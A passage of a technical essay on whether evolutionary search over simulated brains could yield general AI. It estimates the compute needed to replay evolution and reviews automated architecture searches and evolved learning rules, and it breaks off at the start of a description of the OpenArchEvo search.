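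The timing of evolution offers a different kind of evidence. Imagine a burglar who has to pick five locks in a row within an hour, when some of them would normally take days or years. Nearly every attempt fails. In the rare successes, all the hard locks take about the same time to open, however hard they are, and the time left at the end is usually about as long as the gaps between them. The Earth will probably stay habitable for a little over a billion years more, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. If intelligence requires a series of n very unlikely steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes that early is 0.8^n:

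| Number of very unlikely steps | Chance of finishing in the first four-fifths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and a single one could still be almost impossibly unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from our late arrival that intelligence probably is rare. If it normally evolved much faster than it did here, we should have expected to appear earlier, so the remaining theories are mostly ones in which it normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts.

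Evolution's luck adds to the computation needed only if it came in steps that the search must repeat. The origin of life and of multicellular animals may each have been hard steps, but a computer can skip them. Erdil estimates that correcting for the selection effect would raise the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, partly because one long search is more useful than many short, separate ones. He also argues that no correction is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, since a model by the economist Robin Hanson puts hard steps about 300 million years apart. That is hard to believe, because animals have been learning from experience for hundreds of millions of years.

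Neuromorph would avoid some of this problem because it starts from a human brain scan. If the design of our nervous system came from a very lucky accident, the scan should contain some of the result. But if the lucky part of the design was a rule for how connections change, the search would still have to find that rule.

### How the evolution anchor looks in 2026

Cotra's forecast turned out to be too slow, but not because of the evolution anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one, which is based on a single human brain, barely changes the result. The largest error was in expecting better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. When the analyst John Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of the model, he got a forecast of AGI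 in 2030.

We can't assume the computation needed to replay evolution has fallen at the same rate. Researchers made those gains by improving how they train neural networks, and few of the improvements would help simulate worms or choose which creatures breed.

The review gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure. It also confirms that nematodes make up so much of the total that Cotra could ignore every other animal. This dependence on nematodes is a good reason to distrust the anchor as a measure of difficulty. If biologists discovered that the sea floor has ten times as many nematodes as they thought, the anchor would rise tenfold, but nobody would have learned how hard it is to evolve intelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, proposed cutting the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that engineers should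 be able to do much better.

### What today's budgets would buy

The largest training run of 2026 with a public estimate is probably the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that it took almost 10^27 operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, but it said the run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

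At 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating one human brain for a year takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so 10^27 FLOP would be enough for about 30,000 brain-years. With Neuromorph's more detailed neurons, it would be enough for about 260 brain-years, while Kokotajlo's search uses 10 billion.

Larger computing budgets exist in principle. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) puts the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million H100s, each of which does about 10^15 FLOP/s.

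| Budget | Total | Brain-years at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain-years with Neuromorph's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's training run | 10^27 FLOP | 30,000 | 260 |
| Microsoft's site for a year | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 million | 15,000 |
| All AI chips of January 2026, at full speed for a year | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 15 million | 120,000 |

Even with the lower estimate of the computation needed for a brain, the search would need more than 600 times what all the AI chips in the world could provide.

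Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, a single run could provide enough computation for 10 billion brain-years within about eight years at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, or within eleven using Neuromorph's neurons. This growth probably can't continue for that long. Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, and that by 2030 it should be comparable to what New York City uses now. Another seven years of doubling would raise it to 128 times that amount, which is more than the United States uses today.

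The search also has to fit into a reasonable amount of time. GPT-6 Astra's training used roughly as much computation as 100,000 chips running for four months at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If each chip simulated one brain, the brains would run in about real time, and the first generation would be only four months old when the computing budget ran out. To fit 100 generations of one simulated year each into the same four months, the builders would have to split each brain across more than 300 chips, assuming the chips could exchange signals fast enough. That would leave enough chips for only about 300 brains per generation, or 30,000 lifetimes in total, which is half the 60,000 in the foraging experiment with tiny networks.

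## What automated architecture searches have found

Researchers have been searching for network designs automatically for about ten years, but never on anything like the scale of Neuromorph. From these smaller searches we can learn how often variation and selection beat human designers, how much computation that takes, and whether the designs that perform best as small networks also perform best as large ones. We can't learn much about simulated neurons from them, because nearly all the candidates are image classifiers or language models that learn by gradient descent.

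### Searching within limits that people set

Esteban Real's team at Google followed its first evolved image classifiers with a narrower search, which fixed the network's overall layout and evolved only a small module repeated throughout it. This search took 3,150 GPU-days, according to *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026). The resulting classifier, AmoebaNet, misclassified 2.55% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Later methods needed only a few GPU-days, mainly because they trained one large network that contained all the candidates as parts. One of these, DARTS, took 4 GPU-days and had an error rate of 2.76%.

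Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search method contributed to the results. They picked designs at random from the same set of options, stopped training the weak ones early and kept the best. On CIFAR-10 this gave an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method of the time. The two also performed almost equally on a language task. DARTS, another search method, still beat random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything another team would need to repeat the work exactly.

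Random search does well when people have already removed most of the bad options. In the language task, the search chose only the inside of an eight-node module, where each node applied one of four standard functions. People had picked the functions, the number of nodes and everything around the module, so a random design was usually decent. Neuromorph has far more open choices and, if Shah is right, almost no designs that work. Random search would be hopeless there. Selection would have more room to help, but its performance in a space full of decent designs is weak evidence of whether it could.

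### Improvements that disappear

A design found by search also has to keep its advantage when other researchers train it. In 2019, Google researchers used evolutionary search to produce the Evolved Transformer, starting from a population that included the original transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the plain transformer and dozens of other variants, most of them designed by people, all trained under the same conditions. The Evolved Transformer's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was 1.863, slightly worse than the plain transformer's 1.838. It used about a tenth fewer operations than the plain transformer but trained about 12% more slowly. It scored two points higher on a set of language-understanding tasks and seven points lower on summarising.

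Most of the human-designed variants did no better. Narang and colleagues found that the helpful ones mostly either made small changes, such as using a different activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output), or used more parameters or computation. Several other helpful variants had been invented in the same codebase the team used for its tests. To check that it had built the variants correctly, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 of them. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct.

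In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). To measure the effect of luck, they trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts, and its average score on 12 benchmarks typically moved by about 0.2 points. Six changes seemed to help by more than luck would explain. But if you test 19 useless changes and accept a 5% risk of error each time, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look useful. After the team corrected for this, two changes remained, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

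The other results at 3 billion parameters were more encouraging. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the best change at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one, and the one that had come seventh was now first. An evolutionary search chooses parents by ranking its candidates, so small tests may be good enough to reject bad designs but still lead it to choose the wrong parents.

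The choice of score can be just as misleading. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the step that sets how much attention a transformer gives to each earlier word. The modified model's loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its benchmark average fell by 16 points. A search that used loss as its fitness function would have rated this design nearly as good as the baseline.

The full version of Neuromorph would avoid the problem of scale because it tests every candidate at full size, but a version that used less compute by testing small brains first would have to deal with that problem.

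### Mutations written as code

Older searches drew their mutations from a fixed list. Since about 2025, a language model has usually written the mutations. The model receives a parent design's program, its test results, and often some background reading, then writes a changed program.

This lets the search reach any network that the model can write as a program, which is a much larger space. It also makes the mutations much less random. A language model trained on a great deal of text about neural networks can propose plausible changes, whereas a random edit to a program usually breaks it.

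Language models often break programs too. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) asked language models directly for complete new network designs, and only about 6% of the results were valid. Having the models write and check one part of the network at a time raised this to 92%.

### How ASI-ARCH works

ASI-ARCH is the largest of these searches by number of experiments. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) first presented it and compared its designs to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program that human experts hadn't expected. A revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account of the results.

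ASI-ARCH searches for better forms of linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each new word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles, but it is hard to decide what to keep in the summary. The search starts from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects related information already in its summary whenever it adds something new.

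Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The computer picks a parent from the ten best designs so far, plus four more from the next forty as examples.
2. A language model proposes a change and writes the code. It sees summaries of past experiments, and advice from a library of about 150 entries that the team distilled from about 100 research papers.
3. Other checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain obvious errors.
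4. The computer trains the network, and a debugging model repairs the code if it crashes. The system stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline, or whose loss is suspiciously low, since that usually means that the network can see the words it is supposed to predict.
5. A language model writes up what happened, and the write-up becomes available to later experiments.

The fitness function is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

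fitness = (loss score + benchmark score + judge's score) / 3

The loss and benchmark scores measure improvement over DeltaNet. An S-shaped curve converts each improvement to a score, giving 0.5 for a tie and less credit for each further gain. The judge, another language model, rates the design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. The team told it to treat DeltaNet as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor, as a 10. DeltaNet's fitness would therefore be about 0.48.

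The judge's opinion makes up a third of the fitness score, and in practice it came to count for more. After about 900 experiments, further gains in loss and accuracy barely changed the two scores based on them, so the leading designs differed mainly in the judge's score. That score kept rising, which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that the search was still exploring well. It might equally mean that the designs were becoming better fitted to the judge's preferences. The raw loss and accuracy of the top 50 designs also kept improving, which is better evidence that the search was working.

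### What ASI-ARCH found

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over two years on a single chip. That is about a quarter of the chip time AmoebaNet needed, though chips had become much faster by then.

| Stage | Size of network | Training text | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 counted as successes |
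| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | best gained 0.97 points |

About three-quarters of the designs got past the first stage, so DeltaNet can't have been very hard to beat at that size. The tests were also noisy because each benchmark used only 500 questions. Luck could move a single score by about 2 points and the average of seven benchmarks by about 0.8.

The successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate of roughly one for every 17 experiments. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that more computation reliably produces more discoveries. But drawing designs at random, each with a fixed 6% chance of success, would produce the same pattern. If selection were making each generation more promising than the last, we might expect the success rate to rise.

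The final test compared the five chosen designs with three designed by humans on 14 measures of accuracy. Eight of the measures had guided the search, and six were new.

| Design | Designer | Eight benchmarks from the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
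| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-ARCH | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-ARCH | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-ARCH | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-ARCH | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-ARCH | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the test, beat it by 0.34. By the Tencent team's measure of how much scores vary by chance, the 0.97 gain is probably real, but the 0.34 gain could easily be chance, so the claim of "nearly three times" Mamba2's gain is rather unreliable. Scores may also have varied more by chance here than in the Tencent tests, since Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points at 340 million parameters but lost to it by 0.58 at 1.3 billion.

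The winner gained 1.52 points on benchmarks that the search had already used, but only 0.25 on new ones. HierGateNet's gains were more even, at 0.83 and 0.66.

The advantage also shrank as the networks grew. On the seven benchmarks used at every stage, the winner led DeltaNet by 3.1 points at 20 million parameters, 2.9 at 340 million and 1.4 at 1.3 billion. Between 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the leads of ContentSharpRouter and PathGateFusionNet fell from more than 2 points to about 0.7. Longer training may explain part of the drop, because the largest networks also trained on 15 times as much text. Some of the designs may just learn faster at the start, which would raise their scores in a short test.

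In the same setting, the five designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every network in the final test trained on the same amount of text, so in the time it took to train one of the new designs, DeltaNet could have trained on at least a fifth more. Nobody knows how much of the 0.97 points would remain if training time and memory were equal.

Some of the search's findings seem to apply more widely. Xu and colleagues had the system derive general rules from its best designs and apply them to three other families of networks at 340 million parameters. One family, GLA, improved by 2.05 points. The other two improved by 0.35 and 0.14, which is too little to mean much. The team also repeated the search twice in a shortened form, and the two runs progressed in much the same way. This suggests that the original run wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show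 how the designs perform at larger sizes.

### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each component in the 1,773 designs came from the library of human papers, the analysis of earlier experiments, or the model itself.

| Origin of the idea | All designs | The 105 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
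| The model's own originality | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These shares are only as reliable as the model that assigned them, but the general pattern is believable. The successful designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as gates (which control how much of a signal passes through) and convolutions (which mix information from neighbouring words).

This makes ASI-ARCH much weaker evidence about a blind search such as Neuromorph, which has to find each useful part by chance, without the papers that ASI-ARCH could draw on. In the earlier example with 20 open choices, if published research ruled out eight of the ten options for each choice, the 10^20 combinations would fall to about a million. Even the ideas categorized as experience or originality depend heavily on human knowledge, because the model that interpreted the experiments had learned about neural networks from human writing.

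The search did about as well when the team replaced its hand-picked library with one that GPT-5.5 had compiled, though people had written the papers in both.

A Neuromorph builder could use language models in the same way, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues did for spiking networks, and give them neuroscience papers. But although these papers describe many parts of the brain, no one has assembled those parts into a simulation that learns as an animal does. Papers on linear attention, by contrast, describe complete, working designs that a search can start from and improve.

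The table offers some support for selection. Ideas from earlier experiments were more common among the successful designs than among all designs, so the feedback probably helped.

### How much selection adds

The best test of this is Genesys, a system that Cheng and colleagues built. It started with five designs by humans, including a GPT-style transformer and Mamba2, and produced 1,162 new ones, of which 1,062 completed training and testing. In 75% of cases it altered one part of a parent design, in 20% it combined two parents, and in 5% it started from scratch. It trained about a thousand designs at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, down to five at 350 million.

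Cheng and colleagues also ran the search with different pieces missing, and measured how much the average fitness of the population rose over the first 300 designs:

| Version of Genesys | Rise in average fitness |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.10% |
| Without research papers | 3.37% |
| Without test results to guide selection | 2.20% |
| Only the five original designs as parents | 0.01% |

Taking away the test results did more harm than taking away the papers. After 500 designs the difference was larger, with a rise of 5.87% for the complete system and 1.69% for the version that chose parent designs without knowing their scores. This is good evidence that selection contributes to the improvement, even when a language model supplies the mutations. The evidence that papers matter little is weaker, because the language model retained what it had learned in training.

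Despite this progress, the best final design only roughly matched the human-designed transformer. At 350 million parameters, it averaged 61.81% on nine benchmarks, compared with 61.78% for the transformer. The other four new designs scored lower than all three human designs, which were the transformer, Mamba2 and RWKV. Cheng and colleagues report that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine benchmarks, but that count combines wins by all five designs on different tasks.

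EvoTreeNAD, from September 2026, starts with no parent design. A language model writes complete image classifiers, and the system keeps them in a family tree. It scores each design partly by averaging the best few results from its whole branch of the tree, so a mediocre design can remain a parent if it has had excellent offspring. This partly addresses the problem of recognising a crude early network whose descendants will be good, although the system has to produce some of those descendants first.

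Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, with three runs of 100 designs each:

| How the system chose what to develop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, with every design written from scratch | 96.71% |
| Always continue from the best new offspring | 96.77% |
| Average of all results in a branch | 96.32% |
| Average of the best results in a branch | 97.25% |

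The winning rule removed about a sixth of the errors that remained without selection. The other two rules were no better, or slightly worse, than having the language model start afresh each time.

In a longer run, EvoTreeNAD reached an error rate of 2.05% after 0.63 GPU-days. AmoebaNet took about 5,000 times as much chip time to reach 2.55%. EvoTreeNAD's classifier has more than twice as many parameters as AmoebaNet's, but a smaller one from another run reached 2.38%. Yu and colleagues took the older figures from other teams' papers, so some of the difference may come from better training methods and faster chips. The system was tested only on small images, including medical scans, so these results don't show how well it would work on language.

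Simple methods also seem hard to beat. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared systems that evolve programs with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a few earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random without favouring the better ones. Given $20 per problem, the second method equalled or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. At least one of the simple methods was also competitive in three other areas, though none of them was architecture search.

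How researchers set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, where lower scores are better, every method improved the known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider range of solutions, every method reached 0.3482. Li and Talwalkar's results with random search seven years earlier support the same conclusion.

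### Larger models

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most careful test at 1.3 billion parameters. The search used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with notes on a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The copies took turns proposing designs and could read about each other's results. The system gave more turns to copies whose ideas had worked, but it also gave some turns to copies it had tried less.

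This search was limited to 80 proposals, but it tested them much more thoroughly than ASI-ARCH did. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, an ASI-ARCH candidate took about 10^17 FLOP to train in the first stage, while a candidate in this search, with 150 million parameters and about 15 billion training tokens, took over 100 times as much. Liu and colleagues also gave every design the same total computation, so a design that needed more computation per token was trained on less text.

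The best design gives the network a second, simpler memory alongside its main one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category of test. Because both used the same amount of computation, this is better evidence of a real improvement than ASI-ARCH's results. The search still depended on human knowledge, and it stopped improving early without the notes on different fields. When the team rewarded designs only for predicting text, the resulting designs did well less consistently on other tests.

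Liu and colleagues knew about ASI-ARCH, but when they needed a strong starting point for the same problem a year later, they chose Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design. The two other networks they used for comparison were also designed by people.

Searches can already handle somewhat larger models if fewer design choices are left open. *DASH* (2026) describes a method for choosing the type of attention used in different parts of an existing model with 3 billion parameters. The method takes minutes on one GPU and uses gradients instead of evolution. The resulting models were better than the published Jet-Nemotron models at finding information in long texts and about as good at general tasks. But people supplied the types of attention to choose from, as they supplied the parts in the searches of the 2010s.

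All of this work used models far smaller than the leading ones. Training Liu and colleagues' winning design at 1.3 billion parameters took roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. The companies that train the largest models rarely explain how they chose their architectures, so one of them could have run a successful search without outsiders knowing. Tests on small models may also reject designs that would help in large ones. Two of the changes that did badly in Tencent's tests came from teams that had reported gains in much larger models, although Tencent's version of one left out part of the original design.

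## Whether searches rediscover mechanisms found in brains

Kokotajlo predicted that a search over brain-like simulations would rediscover many of evolution's tricks and bypass the rest. Several much smaller searches have produced things that resemble parts of the brain, including specialised modules and a learning rule that matches the behaviour of dopamine neurons. Each result supports the prediction only if the search found the trick without people supplying it.

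On a strict definition, a search rediscovers a mechanism if the mechanism was missing from the starting design, from the parts available to the search, and from what the designer had read. The last condition is hard to meet, because most people who build these searches know some neuroscience, and a language model that writes mutations was trained on a great deal of it. With human designers, we can at least ask whether their knowledge shaped the search.

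The definition has to be strict because a Neuromorph builder needs the search to find mechanisms that nobody knows yet. If a search picks a known mechanism from a list, we learn that the mechanism is useful, but not whether the search could have come up with it.

### Learning rules from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) had less built in than most searches. It evolved entire learning programs from 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, with no derivatives or concepts from machine learning. Each program has three parts: Setup fills a small memory, Predict gives an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after the correct answer appears.

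Programs that learn are extremely rare in such an open search space. On the simple task of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard human-designed method, even though the team had limited the search to the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. In architecture searches, by contrast, random search often does nearly as well as any other method.

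The team then used small neural networks with random weights to generate data, and evolved programs to reproduce their outputs. When the data came from a single network, the winning program contained that network's weights. With many networks, up to 100, no fixed set of weights could reproduce all their outputs, so the program had to learn. The search produced backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight in a layered network contributes to the error.

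This result doesn't meet the strict definition because the team allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match known solutions. Brains also probably don't use backpropagation in this form, because the evolved program sends errors back through the same weights that carry signals forward, whereas a synapse mostly carries signals one way.

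A second experiment removed these restrictions. It began with empty programs and ran 10,000 processes for about five days on the task of telling two kinds of small image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy in the final test, against 82.2% for the human design. It calculates its weight changes correctly, although nobody had given it any calculus. Before some rescaling, the rule is

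change in weight = error × signal 1 × signal 2,

where the weight multiplies the two signals. Neuroscientists have proposed rules of a similar form, in which a chemical signal scales a change that depends on the activity of two connected neurons. The resemblance is loose, because both signals in the evolved program are noisy copies of the input image.

This comes close to a real rediscovery of learning by gradients, though not of a brain mechanism. Human knowledge entered mainly through the three-part layout, which reserved a place for learning and supplied the correct answer at the right moment. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the layout limits what the search can find. For instance, it handles one example at a time and has no loops, so the search would have to evolve each layer of a deeper network separately.

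The number of trials is less encouraging for Neuromorph. The team reports testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. If all 10,000 processes kept that up for five days, they tested roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs. Neuromorph would test ten billion brains, at least a thousand times fewer, and it would probably need a much more complicated learning rule. It would start from a brain scan, but a scan of the wiring doesn't include the learning rule.

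### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The clearest link between an evolved learning rule and the brain involves temporal-difference learning, which compares successive predictions of future reward. The error is

error = reward + discount × next prediction − current prediction.

Suppose an animal expects 5 units of reward. It takes a step, receives 1 unit and now expects 6 more. With a discount of 0.9, which makes later rewards count for less, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The error is positive, so the animal should raise its earlier prediction.

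In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fire in a burst when the animal gets unexpected juice. After the animal learns that a light predicts juice, they fire in a burst when the light comes on instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its normal level. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) adds that some of the temporal-difference model's predictions about animal learning were later confirmed.

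Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a search that arrived at the same rule. They evolved only the formula for the error that an agent tries to reduce, and each formula had at most 20 operations. A typical search ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and tested about 20,000 formulas. Starting from random formulas, the search found the standard temporal-difference rule when the agents practised two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. When they practised only balancing the pole, it found an incomplete version without the discount.

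The parts available to the search already included the reward, the discount, a network for making predictions, a second copy of that network for the next prediction, and an operation for picking the largest of several numbers. The search still had to select and combine these known parts correctly, but, as Byrnes pointed out, the team had built a language that could express existing algorithms. When the team put a known algorithm in the starting population, the final training score was 40% higher, so the search benefited from not having to rediscover everything.

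Human engineers may have provided a better example of rediscovery. According to the 2020 review, the first known use of temporal-difference learning in AI was Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, more than 30 years before the dopamine recordings, so Samuel can't have copied the brain signal. Researchers who developed the method in the 1980s drew on studies of animal conditioning, so the convergence wasn't wholly independent. It still suggests that evolution and engineers can arrive at the same method because it works. But this supports Byrnes, who expects people to design the learning algorithm, at least as much as it supports Kokotajlo.

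Searches with more freedom took longer to become useful. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with minimal built-in structure had not yet beaten hand-made algorithms for learning from rewards. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL beat them three years later. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, which starts out random (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Many agents learn by this rule, each in its own environment, and the computer uses gradients to adjust the rule so that they learn better. A rule developed on 57 Atari games also worked well in new environments.

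*GREMLIN* (2026), which follows DiscoRL's procedure with smaller agents, estimates that DiscoRL's Atari search used about 34 billion steps of experience, some 150 times GREMLIN's own total.

DiscoRL's agents could make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some came to anticipate large rewards, and others came to anticipate how undecided the agent would be later. Brains also anticipate rewards, but that similarity is too general to count as rediscovering a brain mechanism. The result is better evidence for the other half of Kokotajlo's prediction, that a search would find improvements of its own. It isn't evidence about evolutionary search, because DiscoRL used gradients.

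Language models can now write new learning algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of about 40% over its own human-designed baseline on 17 tasks. Some gains are very uncertain. On a task in which a robot pushes an object, for example, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, with a spread of 1,875. Even if the algorithms perform well, a search of this kind can't show that it rediscovered a published mechanism, because the language model may have learned about that mechanism from its training data.

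### Modules that appear when connections have a cost

Brains are modular, meaning that they contain groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and fewer to the outside. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) is the usual reference for the idea that modules evolve because connections carry a penalty. Suppose a network has eight inputs and eight processing units, and must solve two separate problems with four inputs each. Connecting every input to every unit takes 64 connections, while two separate groups of four inputs and four units need only 32. If both designs solve the task and the score includes a penalty for each connection, the modular design scores higher.

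Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended this to hierarchy, in which modules are made of smaller modules. In their simulations, networks didn't evolve a hierarchy without a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical. With the cost, they became modular and hierarchical, performed better and adapted faster to new environments.

The starting networks had no modules, so this result is more interesting than one where the search selects a ready-made module. But the researchers chose the penalty on connections, and they were testing whether it would produce modules. A sceptic can fairly say that they selected for sparse wiring and got it, though the penalty is realistic, since real connections take up space and energy. A builder may be able to copy a pressure like this without understanding the mechanism it produces, which would be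 much easier than designing the mechanism.

Kokotajlo expects a search to rediscover specialised modules, but he also proposes saving computation in a simulated world by letting large brains use no extra energy. If modules evolve mainly because wiring takes resources, removing the energy penalty for large brains could also remove the pressure that produces modules. A builder could restore the penalty, but would first need to know that modules depend on it.

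### Wiring, neuron types and growth

Ducklings swim soon after hatching, so some of their abilities must already be in the wiring. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, evolved networks that work in a similar way. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested the network with six different values of that weight, and kept wiring patterns that performed well on average. They also favoured networks with fewer connections, using the technique from Clune's work on modularity.

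On a task that requires swinging a pole upright and balancing it, the results were:

| How the weights were set | Evolved wiring | Ordinary hand-designed network |
|---|---|---|
| A different random weight for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random weight for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single weight for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| Every weight trained separately | 932 | 918 |

Wiring alone can encode a good deal of behaviour, provided that the weights are at least consistent with each other. But the experiment ruled out learning, so the search could encode behaviour only in the wiring. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce innate skills when a builder designs the search to find them. A search that rewards learning may not produce any, and the evolved wiring lost nearly all of its advantage once the weights were trained.

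Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, fixed the weights at random values and evolved six numbers for each neuron, which determine how it combines its input with a memory of its own past. The networks did about as well as ones with evolved weights on three control tasks. Real brains also have many types of neuron with different dynamics, but Pedersen and Risi had designed the memory into every neuron and allowed each to be different, so evolution only set the numbers.

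Work on evolving plasticity rules, which govern how connections change with activity, has mostly had the same limitation. In the foraging experiments described earlier, people supplied the Hebbian form of the rule and evolution tuned its settings. Samy Bengio and colleagues left the form of the rule more open in 1994, in an early example that Real and colleagues discuss. They evolved a learning rule from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the network it trained had only four neurons.

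A more ambitious approach is to evolve a program that grows the network, as genes do. Shah had asked whether a Neuromorph builder would need to simulate growth to make useful mutations. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which every cell runs the same evolved program and decides from local information whether to change type, divide or adjust a connection. The first version failed because the cells all quickly became the same. The evolved program could in theory have kept them different, but the search didn't find a way.

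The team solved this with two additions. New cells inherit a fixed identity from their parent, and a cell that has just changed stops its neighbours from changing for two steps, a mechanism borrowed from biology called lateral inhibition. The system learned all four movement tasks with inherited identities but never improved on any without them. I count this as evidence against relying on search to fill in missing details, since people had to add by hand a solution that evolution had already found in animals. Growing the networks gradually gave no benefit over a simpler method that set all the weights in one step, though Nisioti and colleagues think it might on harder tasks.

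### OpenArchEvo

OpenArchEvo, a search over spiking networks that Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, is the closest existing test of the Neuromorph idea. Unlike Neuromorph, it doesn't use a brain scan.

The search started with 20 human designs for ordinary sequence models, which the team had adapted to use spikes. A language model then rewrote and combined their code. It could change almost anything inside a block, the unit the network repeats, but the neuron model and the rest of the network stayed fixed. The large weight matrices had to receive spikes as input, though other calculations could use ordinary numbers.

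Each of the ten rounds went as follows:

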